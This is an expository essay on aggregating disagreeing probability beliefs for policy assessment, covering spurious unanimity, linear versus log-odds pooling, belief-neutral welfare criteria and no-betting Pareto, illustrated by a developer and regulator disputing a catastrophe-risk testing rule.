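Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that if each party holds a range of probabilities instead of an exact figure, and the ranges overlap, society can respect everyone by using only probabilities in the overlap. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found that when people also consider some probabilities in their range more plausible than others, the impossibility returns unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. Suppose the developer and the regulator both take seriously anything from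 0.1% to 5%, but the developer finds 2% most plausible and the regulator 2.1%. If society must respect every unanimous preference, it has to ignore either the developer or the regulator.

That would be absurd guidance for an assessor. The tests are worth $10 billion at 2% and $11 billion at 2.1%, and settling that difference doesn't require a dictator. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the Pareto principle is too strong when beliefs differ.

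### Agreement for opposite reasons

A different rule would make developers publish the designs of their systems, which will either speed up the technology or slow it down. An industry group wants it sped up, a campaign group wants it slowed down, and each is 80% sure that publication will have the effect it wants. Each group gains the equivalent of $10 billion if its prediction is right and loses $12 billion if it is wrong. Each therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = $5.6 billion, so both support the rule. But one of them must be wrong, so society suffers a net loss of $2 billion either way.

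Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. His own example, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015), is a poor country that could get a free bridge to a richer, rapidly modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening a way of life they treasure. Mongin denies that their agreement gives an international organisation any reason to pay for the bridge.

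Mongin argues that one person's preference doesn't in itself give anyone else a reason to act. An observer who judges on society's behalf needs reasons, and unless the observer invents them, they must come from the individuals. When unanimity is spurious, the individuals' reasons contradict each other, and the observer has no basis for choosing between them. The observer therefore has no reason to endorse what they all want, and no reason to oppose it. Mongin doesn't assume that anybody is irrational, and each group in the bridge example could defend its view.

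A defender of the Pareto principle could reply that a democracy shouldn't second-guess a unanimous public. Mongin treats legitimacy and welfare as separate issues. The publication rule may be legitimate if the industry and the campaigners both vote for it, but an assessor who reported a benefit of $11.2 billion, the sum of what the two groups expect, would still be giving the legislature a false account of the rule.

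Such cases are not rare. Mongin showed that in Savage's framework they exist whenever two people have different probabilities and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways. They can arise here even though the developer and the regulator both think catastrophe unlikely. Suppose both agree that a lottery draw, unconnected with the technology, has a 51% chance of coming up red. The developer puts the chance of a red draw and no catastrophe at about 51%, and the regulator puts it at about 48%, so only the developer thinks this combined event more likely than not. A policy that depended on the event could win support from both for contradictory reasons.

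Averaging inevitably conflicts with this kind of agreement. An assessor who gave the two groups' beliefs equal weight would put the chance of faster progress at 50%, value the publication rule at −$2 billion, and recommend the one option that neither group wants. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) object to equal-weight averaging partly because they want society to favour an option only if at least one person does. Yet they build their own impossibility proof from a case of spurious unanimity. In the publication example, the option neither group wants is also the only one that avoids a certain loss, so the conflict is a poor argument against averaging.

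### Applying the principle only where probabilities agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, proposed restricting the Pareto principle instead of abandoning it. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, fighting has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight. If they had similar beliefs about who would win, they wouldn't both want to fight. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't use the duellists' agreement to justify the duel, not that it should stop the duel.

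Their restricted condition applies only to options where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They proved that society meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted combination of the individuals' utilities and its belief is a weighted combination of their beliefs, with the belief weights adding up to one. The part about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, which covers options with agreed probabilities.

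The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition applies only where everyone agrees. If everyone gives an event a 50% chance, they are all indifferent between receiving a prize if it happens and receiving the same prize if it doesn't. Society must share their indifference, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. Savage's framework contains so many such events that society can match the shared 50% on all of them only if its belief is a weighted combination of the individuals' beliefs.

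For the testing rule, the assessor may therefore add up the gains and losses, combine the two beliefs, and multiply the results. But the theorem supports averaging less firmly than it may seem to, because it allows negative weights. When only two beliefs are in dispute, such weights can produce any figure. A weight of 202% on the regulator and −102% on the developer gives a 10% probability of catastrophe, twice the regulator's 5%. To keep the result between 0.1% and 5%, the assessor needs a further condition, such as a requirement that society consider one event more likely than another whenever everyone does. The theorem also allows a weight of zero, so it doesn't rule out a dictator, a party whose belief alone determines the result.

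*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) reaches a similar result without starting from the Pareto principle. It starts from the idea that when a choice affects only one person, society should follow that person's preference. People with different beliefs may disagree about whom a choice affects. Suppose, for instance, that exactly one of three events will occur, as in an example adapted from the paper.

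| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Bob's probability | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Who benefits under option F | Both | Ann | Neither |
| Who benefits under option G | Neither | Bob | Both |

Ann thinks that Bob has a 50% chance of benefiting under either option, while her own chance is 75% under F and 25% under G. She concludes that the choice concerns only her and that society should choose F. Bob thinks that Ann's chance is 50% under either option, while his own is 25% under F and 75% under G. He concludes that the choice concerns only him and that society should choose G, but society can't defer to both of them.

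Mori solves this by applying the condition only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on, as Gilboa and colleagues did. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of how well people do by their own standards, leaving out their wishes about other people's lives. Its belief is again a combination of individual beliefs, some of which may have negative weights. Under the testing rule, an activist's wish to see the developer pay, or a developer's concern for the public, would not count as a separate benefit. The developer would still have no right to refuse the tests, because nine-tenths of the damage would fall on others.

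A more practical worry is that the parties may still have evidence they haven't shared. *Bayesian social aggregation* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) criticises the restricted condition because it can bind society to a unanimous preference that everyone would drop if they pooled their information. Mongin had already given an example in which averaging goes badly wrong. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, any average of their answers is 10%, but the observer can infer that both drew white and so the number is certainly even.

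Suppose the developer and the regulator both start by putting the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and each then privately sees a different warning sign that is five times more likely if the catastrophe is coming. Each now reports a risk of 4.8%, so any average of their reports is also 4.8%. But if the signs are independent, together they justify an estimate of about 20%. An assessor should therefore get the parties to share their evidence first, and average their estimates only if they still disagree.

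### Two averages with opposite verdicts

Suppose they have done that and still hold 0.1% and 5%. Averaging the two probabilities, which is called linear pooling, gives 2.55%. The main alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds. The parties' odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 19, so this means taking the square root of 999 × 19, which gives odds of about 1 to 138, or a probability of 0.72%. Both methods treat the parties equally, but their results fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. The testing rule is worth +$15.5 billion at 2.55% and −$2.8 billion at 0.72%.

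Linear pooling is easy to interpret. An assessor who thinks that one of the parties is right, and that each is equally likely to be, should combine their beliefs this way. It also gives the midpoint of the two valuations of the rule, −$9 billion and +$40 billion. And the pooled risk of catastrophe doesn't depend on how finely the assessor divides the other outcomes.

Log-odds pooling lacks this last property. With more than two outcomes, the equivalent method is geometric pooling, which multiplies the parties' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the assessor divides the safe outcome into commercial success and commercial failure. The developer gives these 90% and 9.9%, and the regulator gives them 15% and 80%. Both parties' probabilities of catastrophe are unchanged, but the pooled probability rises from 0.72% to 1.08%,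 and the rule goes from a loss of $2.8 billion to a gain of $0.8 billion. A dispute about sales seems irrelevant to whether the tests are worthwhile, yet here it changes the answer.

The case for log-odds pooling is that, unlike linear averaging, it gives the same result whether the assessor combines the parties' beliefs before or after they are updated on new evidence. In the earlier example, both parties consider a test result ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming. If the assessor takes the linear average first and then applies Bayes' rule, the probability rises from 2.55% to 20.7%. If the parties update first, their new figures are 0.99% and 34.5%, and the linear average is 17.7%. Log-odds pooling gives 6.8% in either order.

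Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, turned this into a general argument. He required a group to rank options by expected utility and to revise its preferences by Bayes' rule as it learns. He found that, given a minimal version of the Pareto principle and a continuity condition, the group can meet both requirements only if it combines its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. A group that combines values and beliefs linearly meets the first requirement but not the second.

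A supporter of linear pooling can reasonably reply that the assessor should update the weights too. The regulator gave the alarming test result a higher probability than the developer did, so the result is some evidence that the regulator is the better forecaster. If the assessor raises the regulator's weight from 50% to 59%, as Bayes' rule implies, averaging the updated beliefs gives 20.7%, and the order of averaging and updating no longer matters. Dietrich's argument is stronger against an assessor who has fixed the weights for a reason other than forecasting skill, such as giving each party an equal say.

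Linear pooling is also awkward when a risk has several steps, because averaging the parties' probabilities for each step gives a different result from averaging their overall probabilities. Suppose, as before, that the developer puts the chance of a fault at 2% and the chance of failing to contain it at 5%, while the regulator puts them at 10% and 50%. Averaging each step gives 6% and 27.5%, which multiply to 1.65%. Averaging the overall probabilities, 0.1% and 5%, gives 2.55%. The tests would be worth $6.5 billion at the first figure and $15.5 billion at the second.

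The two methods also respond differently to extreme figures. Under linear pooling with equal weights, a regulator who says anything above 2% gets the rule approved even if the developer says zero. Under log-odds pooling, if the regulator says 5%, the developer can block the rule by naming any figure below about 0.19%, and a claim of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero whatever anyone else believes. An assessor who suspects one side of misstating its belief should consider this before choosing a method.

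Linear pooling seems the better starting point for the testing rule, provided the weights express how likely each party is to be right. The parties have different accounts of how the technology and society would behave, and at most one of these can be accurate. Log-odds pooling would make more sense if the parties shared an account and had each made rough estimates from it, with errors as likely to halve the odds as to double them. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on where the parties' figures came from. How to weigh the developer's losses against the public's is a separate, ethical question, and we shouldn't expect one theorem to answer both.

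### Choosing the weights

The weights matter at least as much as the method. The table shows how the verdict on the testing rule changes with the weight given to the regulator's estimate of 5%. The developer's estimate of 0.1% gets the remaining weight.

| Weight on the regulator's belief | Linear pooling | Net value of the rule | Log-odds pooling | Net value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59% | −$4.1bn | 0.15% | −$8.5bn |
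| 25% | 1.33% | +$3.3bn | 0.27% | −$7.3bn |
| 50% | 2.55% | +$15.5bn | 0.72% | −$2.8bn |
| 75% | 3.78% | +$27.8bn | 1.92% | +$9.2bn |

The rule passes under linear pooling if the regulator's weight is above 18.4%, but under log-odds pooling only if that weight is above 58.3%. With two beliefs, choosing a pooling method amounts to choosing weights. For example, log-odds pooling with equal weights gives 0.72%, as would linear pooling with a 12.7% weight on the regulator.

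Even with equal weights, the assessor must decide whom to count. So far the average has included only the developer and the regulator. The public, like the regulator, believes 5%. Counting it as an equal third party raises the log-odds average to 1.39% and turns the rule from a loss of $2.8 billion into a gain of $3.9 billion. If the public reached 5% through its own judgement, there is a case for counting it. If it is repeating what the regulator announced, the assessor has counted one opinion twice. Giving every citizen an equal weight would bring the average close to 5%, and the developer's view would hardly matter.

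Weighting by accuracy is more defensible in principle, since the aim is to estimate a probability, not to divide influence among the parties. But the available track records provide too little evidence to set the weights. Weighting by what each party stands to lose would give the public 90% and the developer 10%, but having more to lose from a catastrophe doesn't make someone better at predicting it.

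The theorems don't determine which belief weights to use. Gilboa and colleagues require only that the weights add up to one, and an assessor who picks 15% or 20% for the regulator under linear pooling has in effect picked the verdict. Some economists therefore avoid choosing a single average. Brunnermeier and colleagues approve a change only if it raises welfare under every mixture of the parties' beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, let society keep a set of weighted averages.

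## When does a rule pass under every belief in dispute?

An assessor doesn't have to choose how to weight the parties' beliefs if every weighting gives the same verdict on a rule. Brunnermeier and colleagues base their belief-neutral criterion on this idea. For the testing rule, the weighted averages of the parties' beliefs cover every probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%. The assessor applies each probability to both the developer and the public, and checks whether the rule raises social welfare every time.

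### The pillow bet

The standard illustration is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what was inside a pillow. Joe thought it was natural down, Bob thought it was an artificial filling, and each was 90% sure he was right. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. Settling the bet meant cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then spend $50 on a new one. Each man expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, so both wanted to bet.

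Yet the bet was certain to leave the two of them $50 poorer in total, because the $100 only moved from one to the other and the pillow was gone. If we apply Joe's belief to both men, Joe gains $35 and Bob loses $85. If we apply Bob's belief, the figures are reversed, and at 50% each man loses $25. The total is −$50 every time, so an assessor can reject the bet without knowing anything about pillows. (If the men were betting for fun, the entertainment might be worth $50, but the assessor could ask them.)

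The previous section's rule requiring developers to publish their designs fails in the same way, since society loses $2 billion whichever group is right about its effects. Mongin concluded only that an observer has no reason to endorse what both groups want. Under the belief-neutral criterion, the observer also has a reason to oppose it.

### Two versions of the criterion

Let π₁ to πₙ be the parties' beliefs, each of them a full list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. A mixture is π = *h*₁π₁ + … + *h*ₙπₙ, where no *h* is negative and they sum to one. Social welfare under the mixture is

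*W*(π) = λ₁E[*u*₁] + … + λₙE[*u*ₙ].

Here E[*u*₁] is the first party's expected utility, calculated with the mixture rather than that party's own belief, and λ₁ is the weight society gives that party's welfare. One option is belief-neutral superior to another if *W* is at least as high for every mixture and strictly higher for at least one. The test varies the *h* weights freely but keeps the λ weights fixed. Adding up dollars, as we did for the testing rule, sets every λ to one.

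The choice of λ can affect the verdict. Suppose society cared three times as much about Joe's dollars as about Bob's. Under Joe's belief, the bet would then raise welfare, because three times his $35 gain exceeds Bob's $85 loss. Under Bob's belief, it would still lower welfare, so the bet would get no verdict.

Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore give a second version, based on Pareto efficiency, that needs no λ weights. An outcome is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every mixture, some feasible alternative makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from one mixture to the next. Under Joe's belief, both men would do better if they kept the pillow and Bob paid Joe $80, since Joe would get $80 instead of $35 and Bob would lose $80 instead of $85. Under Bob's belief, both would do better if Joe paid Bob $80. Every mixture in between also has a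 suitable payment, so the bet is inefficient whatever weight society gives each man.

An outcome is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists under any mixture. The paper proves that this holds exactly when, for each mixture, some set of positive λ weights makes the outcome the best available. This version avoids judging whose welfare matters more, but it only sorts outcomes into always efficient, always inefficient, and the rest, and doesn't directly compare two options. An assessor who has to compare having a rule with not having it will usually find the version with fixed weights more useful.

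### Why the extreme beliefs are enough

There are infinitely many mixtures, but the assessor usually needs to check only the beliefs that the parties actually hold. A rule changes total welfare by a fixed amount in each outcome, so mixing two beliefs mixes the rule's two expected values in the same proportions. If the developer's belief gets a weight of *h*, the testing rule is worth

*h* × (−9) + (1 − *h*) × 40

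billion dollars. This is negative when *h* is close to one and positive when it is close to zero, so the testing rule gets no verdict. If both values had been positive, no mixture of them could have been negative. The same shortcut works when people are risk averse, because expected utility is also a probability-weighted average.

Suppose a cheaper rule requires the developer to report every dangerous result from its own experiments to the regulator, which can then insist on a repair. Everyone agrees that this rule costs $0.5 billion and removes 80% of the risk. Its value in billions of dollars is 800*p* − 0.5, which is +$0.3 billion at the developer's 0.1% and +$39.5 billion at the regulator's 5%. The rule breaks even at a probability of 0.0625%, which is below both parties' beliefs, so it passes under every mixture of them.

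Adding the reporting rule as an option changes the assessment of the testing rule. The table compares the choices at the two beliefs and at their midpoint.

| Change | At 0.1% | At 2.55% | At 5% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule instead of no rule | −$9bn | +$15.5bn | +$40bn | None |
| Reporting rule instead of no rule | +$0.3bn | +$19.9bn | +$39.5bn | Passes |
| Testing rule instead of reporting rule | −$9.3bn | −$4.4bn | +$0.5bn | None |
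| Testing rule in addition to reporting rule | −$9.8bn | −$4.9bn | $0 | Fails |

If the reporting rule is already in force, the tests would remove only the remaining fifth of the risk. Even the regulator values that at no more than the $10 billion the tests cost, and under every other mixture the tests cost more than they are worth. The regulator also gives up only $0.5 billion, by its own belief, if it accepts the reporting rule instead of the tests. An assessor who compared the testing rule only with doing nothing would see a dispute over $49 billion and miss an option that gives the regulator almost everything it wants.

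The parties must also agree on how well the rule works, because that is a belief too. At a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the reporting rule is worth its cost only if it removes more than half of that risk. If the developer thought that reporting would remove only 40%, it would value the rule for society at −$0.1 billion, and there would be no verdict.

The reporting rule also passes without the developer's support. Under the developer's own belief, the rule costs it $0.5 billion and saves it an expected $0.08 billion, leaving it $0.42 billion worse off, while the public gains $0.72 billion. The total is positive as long as a dollar to the developer counts for less than about 1.7 times as much as a dollar to the public. This result does not determine whether anyone should compensate the developer.

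The shortcut can fail when a risk has several steps. Brunnermeier and colleagues define a belief as a set of probabilities for moving from each state of the world to the next, and they mix those probabilities step by step. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a fault at 1% and the chance of failing to contain it at 50%, while the regulator puts them at 50% and 1%. Both put the overall risk at 0.5%, so both conclude that the testing rule would cost society $5 billion. But mixing their probabilities equally at each step gives 25.5% for each, or an overall risk of 6.5%, at which the tests are worth $55 billion. The rule therefore fails under both parties' beliefs but passes under a mixture of them. This can't happen with the step-by-step figures in the previous section, because the regulator there is more worried about both steps. When the parties are worried about different steps, the assessor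 has to check the mixtures as well.

### How strict a rule can pass

Regulators can often adjust how much safety work they require. Without a rule, a developer will spend on safety until one more dollar saves it only one dollar of expected damage. Since it bears a tenth of the damage, that last dollar also saves the public nine dollars, even under the developer's own belief. Requiring somewhat more spending therefore passes under every mixture. Further increases also pass, up to the amount the developer would choose if it had to pay for all the damage. At that amount, the last dollar saves society exactly one dollar under the developer's belief.

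The belief-neutral criterion can thus justify a rule that corrects for external harm, but not the extra strictness that only the regulator's higher estimate of the risk supports. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, so no requirement that costs more than that can pass, however effective it is.

A stricter rule can pass if the parties disagree about individual cases but agree about the total. Brunnermeier and colleagues use seat belts as their example. Every motorist knows what share of motorists will have an accident, but each is certain that it will happen to somebody else. Suppose there are 1,000 motorists, 20 of whom will each suffer $10,000 of damage that a belt would prevent, and the nuisance of wearing a belt is equivalent to losing $50. Nobody wears one, so the accidents cost $200,000. A law that makes everybody wear one costs $50,000. The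 motorists disagree about who the 20 will be, but any mixture of their beliefs still implies 20 accidents, so the law passes, even though going without a belt harms nobody else. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could support making banks hold more capital, if each bank expects losses to strike only its rivals.

The testing rule would pass for the same reason if developers were optimistic about themselves but not about the technology. Suppose 20 firms agree that exactly one will cause the catastrophe unless it tests first, but each puts its own chance of being that firm at 0.1%. Testing all 20 would cost $200 billion and save $1,000 billion, whichever mixture the assessor used. Each firm would still think its own tests a waste of money. An assessor should therefore ask a developer to estimate the risk from the whole industry as well as from its own product. This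 wouldn't help in the original dispute, because the developer and the regulator disagree about the technology itself.

### Precedents from finance

Economists have used similar reasoning to defend limits on financial trading without deciding which traders are right. *Optimal Financial Transaction Taxes* (Dávila, 2020) models investors who trade a single risky asset. They trade partly for reasons that benefit both sides, such as offsetting other risks they face, and partly because they disagree about what the asset will pay. The government taxes each trade at a flat rate, returns the revenue to investors, and measures everyone's welfare using the same belief about what the asset will pay.

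Dávila finds that the best tax rate is half the difference between the average returns that buyers and sellers expect. The averages give more weight to investors whose trading responds more to the tax. If buyers expect a return one percentage point higher than sellers do, the best tax is 0.5%. The best rate is above zero whenever some investors disagree and their beliefs are unrelated to their other reasons for trading, even if disagreement drives only a small part of trading. When disagreement drives 30% of trading, his calibrated model gives a rate of 0.37%. If investors traded only because they disagreed, the best tax would be high enough to stop all trading.

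The tax rate doesn't depend on which common belief the government uses. The supply of the asset is fixed, so if the tax leads one investor to hold one share fewer, another must hold one more, and the two changes cancel out whatever the government thinks a share will pay. This result also requires that the government not use the tax to redistribute money between investors. Leaving aside price changes and refunds, every investor thinks the tax makes them worse off, just as both men would have objected to a ban on the pillow bet.

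Caballero and Simsek's *A Risk-Centric Model of Demand Recessions and Speculation* studies limits on risk-taking during a boom. In their model, optimistic investors sell pessimistic ones insurance against a recession. If the recession comes, the optimists must pay out just when asset prices most depend on their money. Falling prices then reduce everyone's spending, and the central bank cannot offset this because interest rates are already at zero. Individual investors ignore this effect on others, so optimists take too much risk.

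Caballero and Simsek prove that a small limit on the optimists' risk-taking improves outcomes under either group's beliefs. With a one-off transfer between the groups, it can also make everyone better off by their own beliefs. The proof assumes that optimists and pessimists agree about the chance of the boom ending, although they may disagree about how soon a recession would end. Without that assumption, they rely on simulations. In one, optimists put the yearly chance of recession at about 4% and pessimists at about 20%. Tightening the limit helps under both beliefs until optimists behave as if the chance were 10.4%. Tightening it further helps only under the pessimists' belief.

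This belief-neutral test counts only the welfare lost because the economy produces less than it could. It leaves out what investors expect to win from one another. The same limit can reduce welfare if the government imposes it during a recession, because it then pushes asset prices down further.

The argument applies only partly to catastrophe rules. Dávila's government can ignore its own belief because that belief is multiplied by the change in total shareholdings, which is zero. In the testing rule, the probability is multiplied by a loss of $1,000 billion, which no other party gains. Brunnermeier and colleagues made a similar distinction in a 2012 presentation, saying that their criterion doesn't apply to one person's irrational behaviour against nature. A developer that releases a dangerous technology is partly betting against nature in this sense, but the criterion still applies to some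 extent because the developer also exposes the public to the danger.

Caballero and Simsek's argument comes closer, because it concerns an external harm that exists under both beliefs. A small limit does more good than harm because investors lose very little by moving slightly away from the choice they think best. The same is true of a developer that has to spend slightly more on safety than it would have chosen, but not of one that has to meet a single $10 billion requirement.

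Disagreement isn't always a reason for restriction, even in finance. In another of Brunnermeier and colleagues' examples, a firm wants to pay for a worthwhile project by selling an old asset, but buyers fear the asset is worthless and offer too little. If some buyers are too optimistic about what the asset will pay, they bid up the price and the project goes ahead. Nobody disputes the project's value, so this outcome is efficient under every mixture of the buyers' beliefs.

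### When the ranking is incomplete

A critic can object that the criterion gives no answer in the disputes where assessors most need one. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that the ranking is incomplete, and illustrate this by changing the pillow bet. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the filling is poisonous, while Joe thinks the chance is only 10%. Opening the pillow costs $50 if the filling is safe, but is worth $100 to society if it is poisonous, because the pillow can then be removed. The bet is worth −$35 by Joe's belief and +$85 by Bob's, so the criterion gives no verdict.

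The paper replies that this happens because the answer really does depend on what is in the pillow, and that the criterion still gives clear answers in many financial models. That is a fair defence of a criterion meant to find wasteful bets. But the paper also recommends that a planner who gets no verdict "avoid any market intervention". For the testing rule, this would mean no tests, which is what the developer wanted.

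The default of leaving people alone is reasonable for a bet between two willing adults, because it at least respects their choices. The public has made no such choice about the technology and would suffer nine-tenths of the damage. Leaving the developer alone also means acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 1%. A tie-breaker such as avoiding the worst possible outcome might lead to the opposite decision, but it needs its own justification.

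A single confident dissenter can also prevent a verdict. Suppose 100 specialists put the risk at 5% and one puts it at 0.05%. The average of their beliefs is still 4.95%, and at that figure the reporting rule is worth $39.1 billion. But at 0.05% it is worth −$0.1 billion, so it no longer passes under every belief. Likewise, if everyone else put the risk below 1%, one person who said 2% could stop the assessor from rejecting the testing rule. The dissenter can't force the opposite verdict, but if the default is to do nothing, blocking approval is enough to keep a rule from taking effect.

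This gives the developer a reason to misstate its belief. If it put the risk below 0.625%, it would privately prefer no reporting rule, and it could block the rule by claiming a figure below 0.0625%. Under linear pooling with equal weights, that claim would have made almost no difference.

### Whose beliefs count

Brunnermeier and colleagues start from the beliefs of the people in their model, but let the planner exclude a belief known to be wrong or include others that may be right. This addresses the problem of the lone dissenter, but the planner must then choose which beliefs count, which the criterion was supposed to avoid. An assessor who excluded the 0.05% estimate would need a reason other than its effect on the verdict. A record of poor forecasts about the system's faults might be such a reason.

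It is harder to decide whether the regulator's belief should count. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider an investor who has put most of her wealth into one company, and an observer who thinks this unwise. They say they cannot condemn her choice under their criterion, because nothing settles whether she or the observer is right. By the same logic, one could argue that only the people who gain or lose from a rule should supply beliefs. The public in our example also believes 5%, so excluding the regulator changes nothing. But if the public trusted the developer and accepted 0.1%, excluding the regulator would change the testing rule's result from no verdict to outright failure. It seems better to include a regulator that has studied the evidence, since the aim is to cover the probabilities that might be right, and a person can be right about a risk without being exposed to it.

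Other economists define the range of beliefs by what is reasonable, not by what people actually believe. Walden and Heyerdahl-Larsen (2015), in *Efficiency and Distortions in a Production Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, call an outcome inefficient if a planner could improve on it without deciding which belief in a reasonable set is correct. They find that competitive markets are always inefficient in this sense when people's beliefs differ. *On efficiency in disagreement economies* (2023) shows that several criteria of this kind are equivalent under technical conditions that some standard economic models satisfy. The choice of criterion may therefore matter less than the choice of beliefs to include.

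The criterion also assumes that the planner is sure some beliefs are distorted. The paper mainly considers distortions from psychological biases such as overconfidence, and it suggests looking for evidence of them by elimination. For example, some people invest heavily in their own employer and tend to lose money by it. The investment doesn't reduce their risk, because their wages already depend on the company, and if they had inside knowledge they would have made a profit. Mistaken beliefs are therefore the likely explanation.

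No comparable record exists for the catastrophe, and a developer and a regulator may disagree because they started from different priors, a possibility the paper sets aside. An assessor can still use the criterion without accusing either side of bias, because the reason for applying one probability to everyone is that they all face the same catastrophe.

### If the truth lies outside the range

The developer and the regulator could both be wrong. If the true probability were 0.01%, the reporting rule would pass the test and still cost society $0.42 billion. Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that their criterion is meant to detect losses caused by disagreement and may miss losses caused by an error everyone shares. They think it remains useful in such cases because it can still detect part of the waste.

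If the true risk lies outside the range of the parties' beliefs, the verdict may still hold, depending on the rule. The pillow bet loses $50 at any probability, so it would fail even if both men were badly wrong. The reporting rule would still pass if the true risk were above 5%, and would be worth even more than the regulator thinks. It is a mistake only if the risk is below 0.0625%, but the developer's estimate of 0.1% is just 1.6 times that figure. An assessor who doubts that the true risk lies between the parties' estimates should therefore report the break-even probability next to the verdict.

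## When is agreement on a rule more than a bet?

The reporting rule passes under every belief in dispute, but the developer would object because it believes the rule would cost it $0.42 billion. The public could offer to cover that cost. If the developer then accepted the rule willingly, both sides would expect to gain, which economists normally take as proof that a change is an improvement. But people who make a bet also expect to gain, as the two men who cut open the pillow did. An assessor therefore needs a way to tell whether such a deal is an improvement or just a bet.

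### Tastes and beliefs

Suppose two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, and the other likes bananas twice as much as apples. If they swap so that each has two of their favourite, both are better off. Now suppose two other people each have a dollar. One thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, and the other thinks there is a one-third chance. They agree that the first will get both dollars if it does, and the second will if it doesn't. Each now expects to have $1.33 instead of $1.

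In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues compare a trade of fruit with a bet on the price of oil because the same equations describe both. One fruit trader can prefer apples and the other bananas without contradiction, but the chance of expensive oil can't be both two-thirds and one-third. The fruit traders could lose some fruit in the exchange and still both be better off. If the oil traders had to pay any fee, at least one of them would expect to lose, whatever single probability they both used.

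Sometimes only the reason for a trade shows whether it is a bet. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) imagine a woman who sells a ring for $100. If the buyer finds the ring beautiful, nobody has grounds to object. But if he buys it because he thinks it will show him the future, and she sells it only because she is sure it won't, then one of them must be wrong, even though the ring and the price are the same.

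The distinction would disappear if beliefs were part of people's preferences, as in the defence of the Happyville residents' fears. Gilboa and colleagues don't accept that, because people can use evidence to persuade one another about a probability, even when nobody can measure it.

### The no-betting test

A change satisfies no-betting Pareto dominance, or passes the no-betting test for short, if it meets two conditions. Everyone it affects must prefer it by their own belief. There must also be at least one belief, *p*₀, under which all of them would gain if they shared it. Let *g* be the situation before the change, *f* the situation after it, and *u*ᵢ the utility of party *i*. The second condition is then

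E₀[*u*ᵢ(*f*)] > E₀[*u*ᵢ(*g*)] for every affected party *i*,

where E₀ is the expected value calculated with *p*₀. The parties don't have to hold this belief, or agree on any other.

The oil trade fails because one trader gains only if the chance of expensive oil is above 50%, and the other only if it is below. Many deals between people who disagree pass. For example, an entrepreneur has an idea for a company that will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90%, but won't risk her only $1 million on it. An investor who puts the chance at 30% supplies the $1 million in return for half the profit. He gains on average if the chance of success is above 18%, and she gains at any chance above zero, because she risks no money. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still expect to gain if they agreed on either estimate.

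Gilboa and colleagues also characterise the second condition without referring to beliefs. It holds exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected parties, the weighted sum of their gains is positive in at least one outcome. The rule requiring developers to publish their designs fails this condition. The industry group and the campaign group both support the rule, but whichever is right gains $10 billion and the other loses $12 billion. With equal weights, the sum is negative in both outcomes, so no shared belief could justify their agreement.

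The proof treats the problem as a game. One player picks an outcome, the other picks a party, and the first player receives whatever that party gains in that outcome. A shared belief under which every party expects to gain is a way of picking outcomes at random that gives the first player a positive average payoff, whichever party the second player picks. By the minimax theorem, such a belief exists exactly when, for every set of weights the second player could use to pick a party at random, the first player has a reply with a positive average payoff.

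The test is named for a further result, that no bet can pass it when everyone is risk neutral or risk averse. Gilboa and colleagues define a bet as a deal that only moves money between people whose wealth was certain beforehand. For all of them to gain under a shared belief, their total expected wealth would have to rise, but a bet adds nothing to the total in any outcome.

When parties accept a deal that fails the second condition, they also reveal that they disagree. An outsider who knows how they value money, but not their exact beliefs, could then design a bet that at least two of them would accept from any safe starting position, and keep a small fee. The entrepreneur's deal doesn't give an outsider this opportunity, because two people who both put the chance of success at 50% might have made it too.

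### A stricter test

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter alternative, Unanimity Pareto, which requires every affected party to gain under every party's belief. With two parties, the assessor has to check four expected gains.

Two family conversations illustrate the difference between the no-betting test and the unanimity test. In the first, a mother whose children want to trade with each other may not know which of them is mistaken. She can apply the no-betting test by asking them for a single set of odds under which both would be better off. If they can't produce one, at least one of them is mistaken. In the second, a father hears that his daughter wants to trade with a stranger. He points out that if she is right about the odds, the stranger is making a mistake and she is taking advantage of it. The unanimity test rules out trades of this kind.

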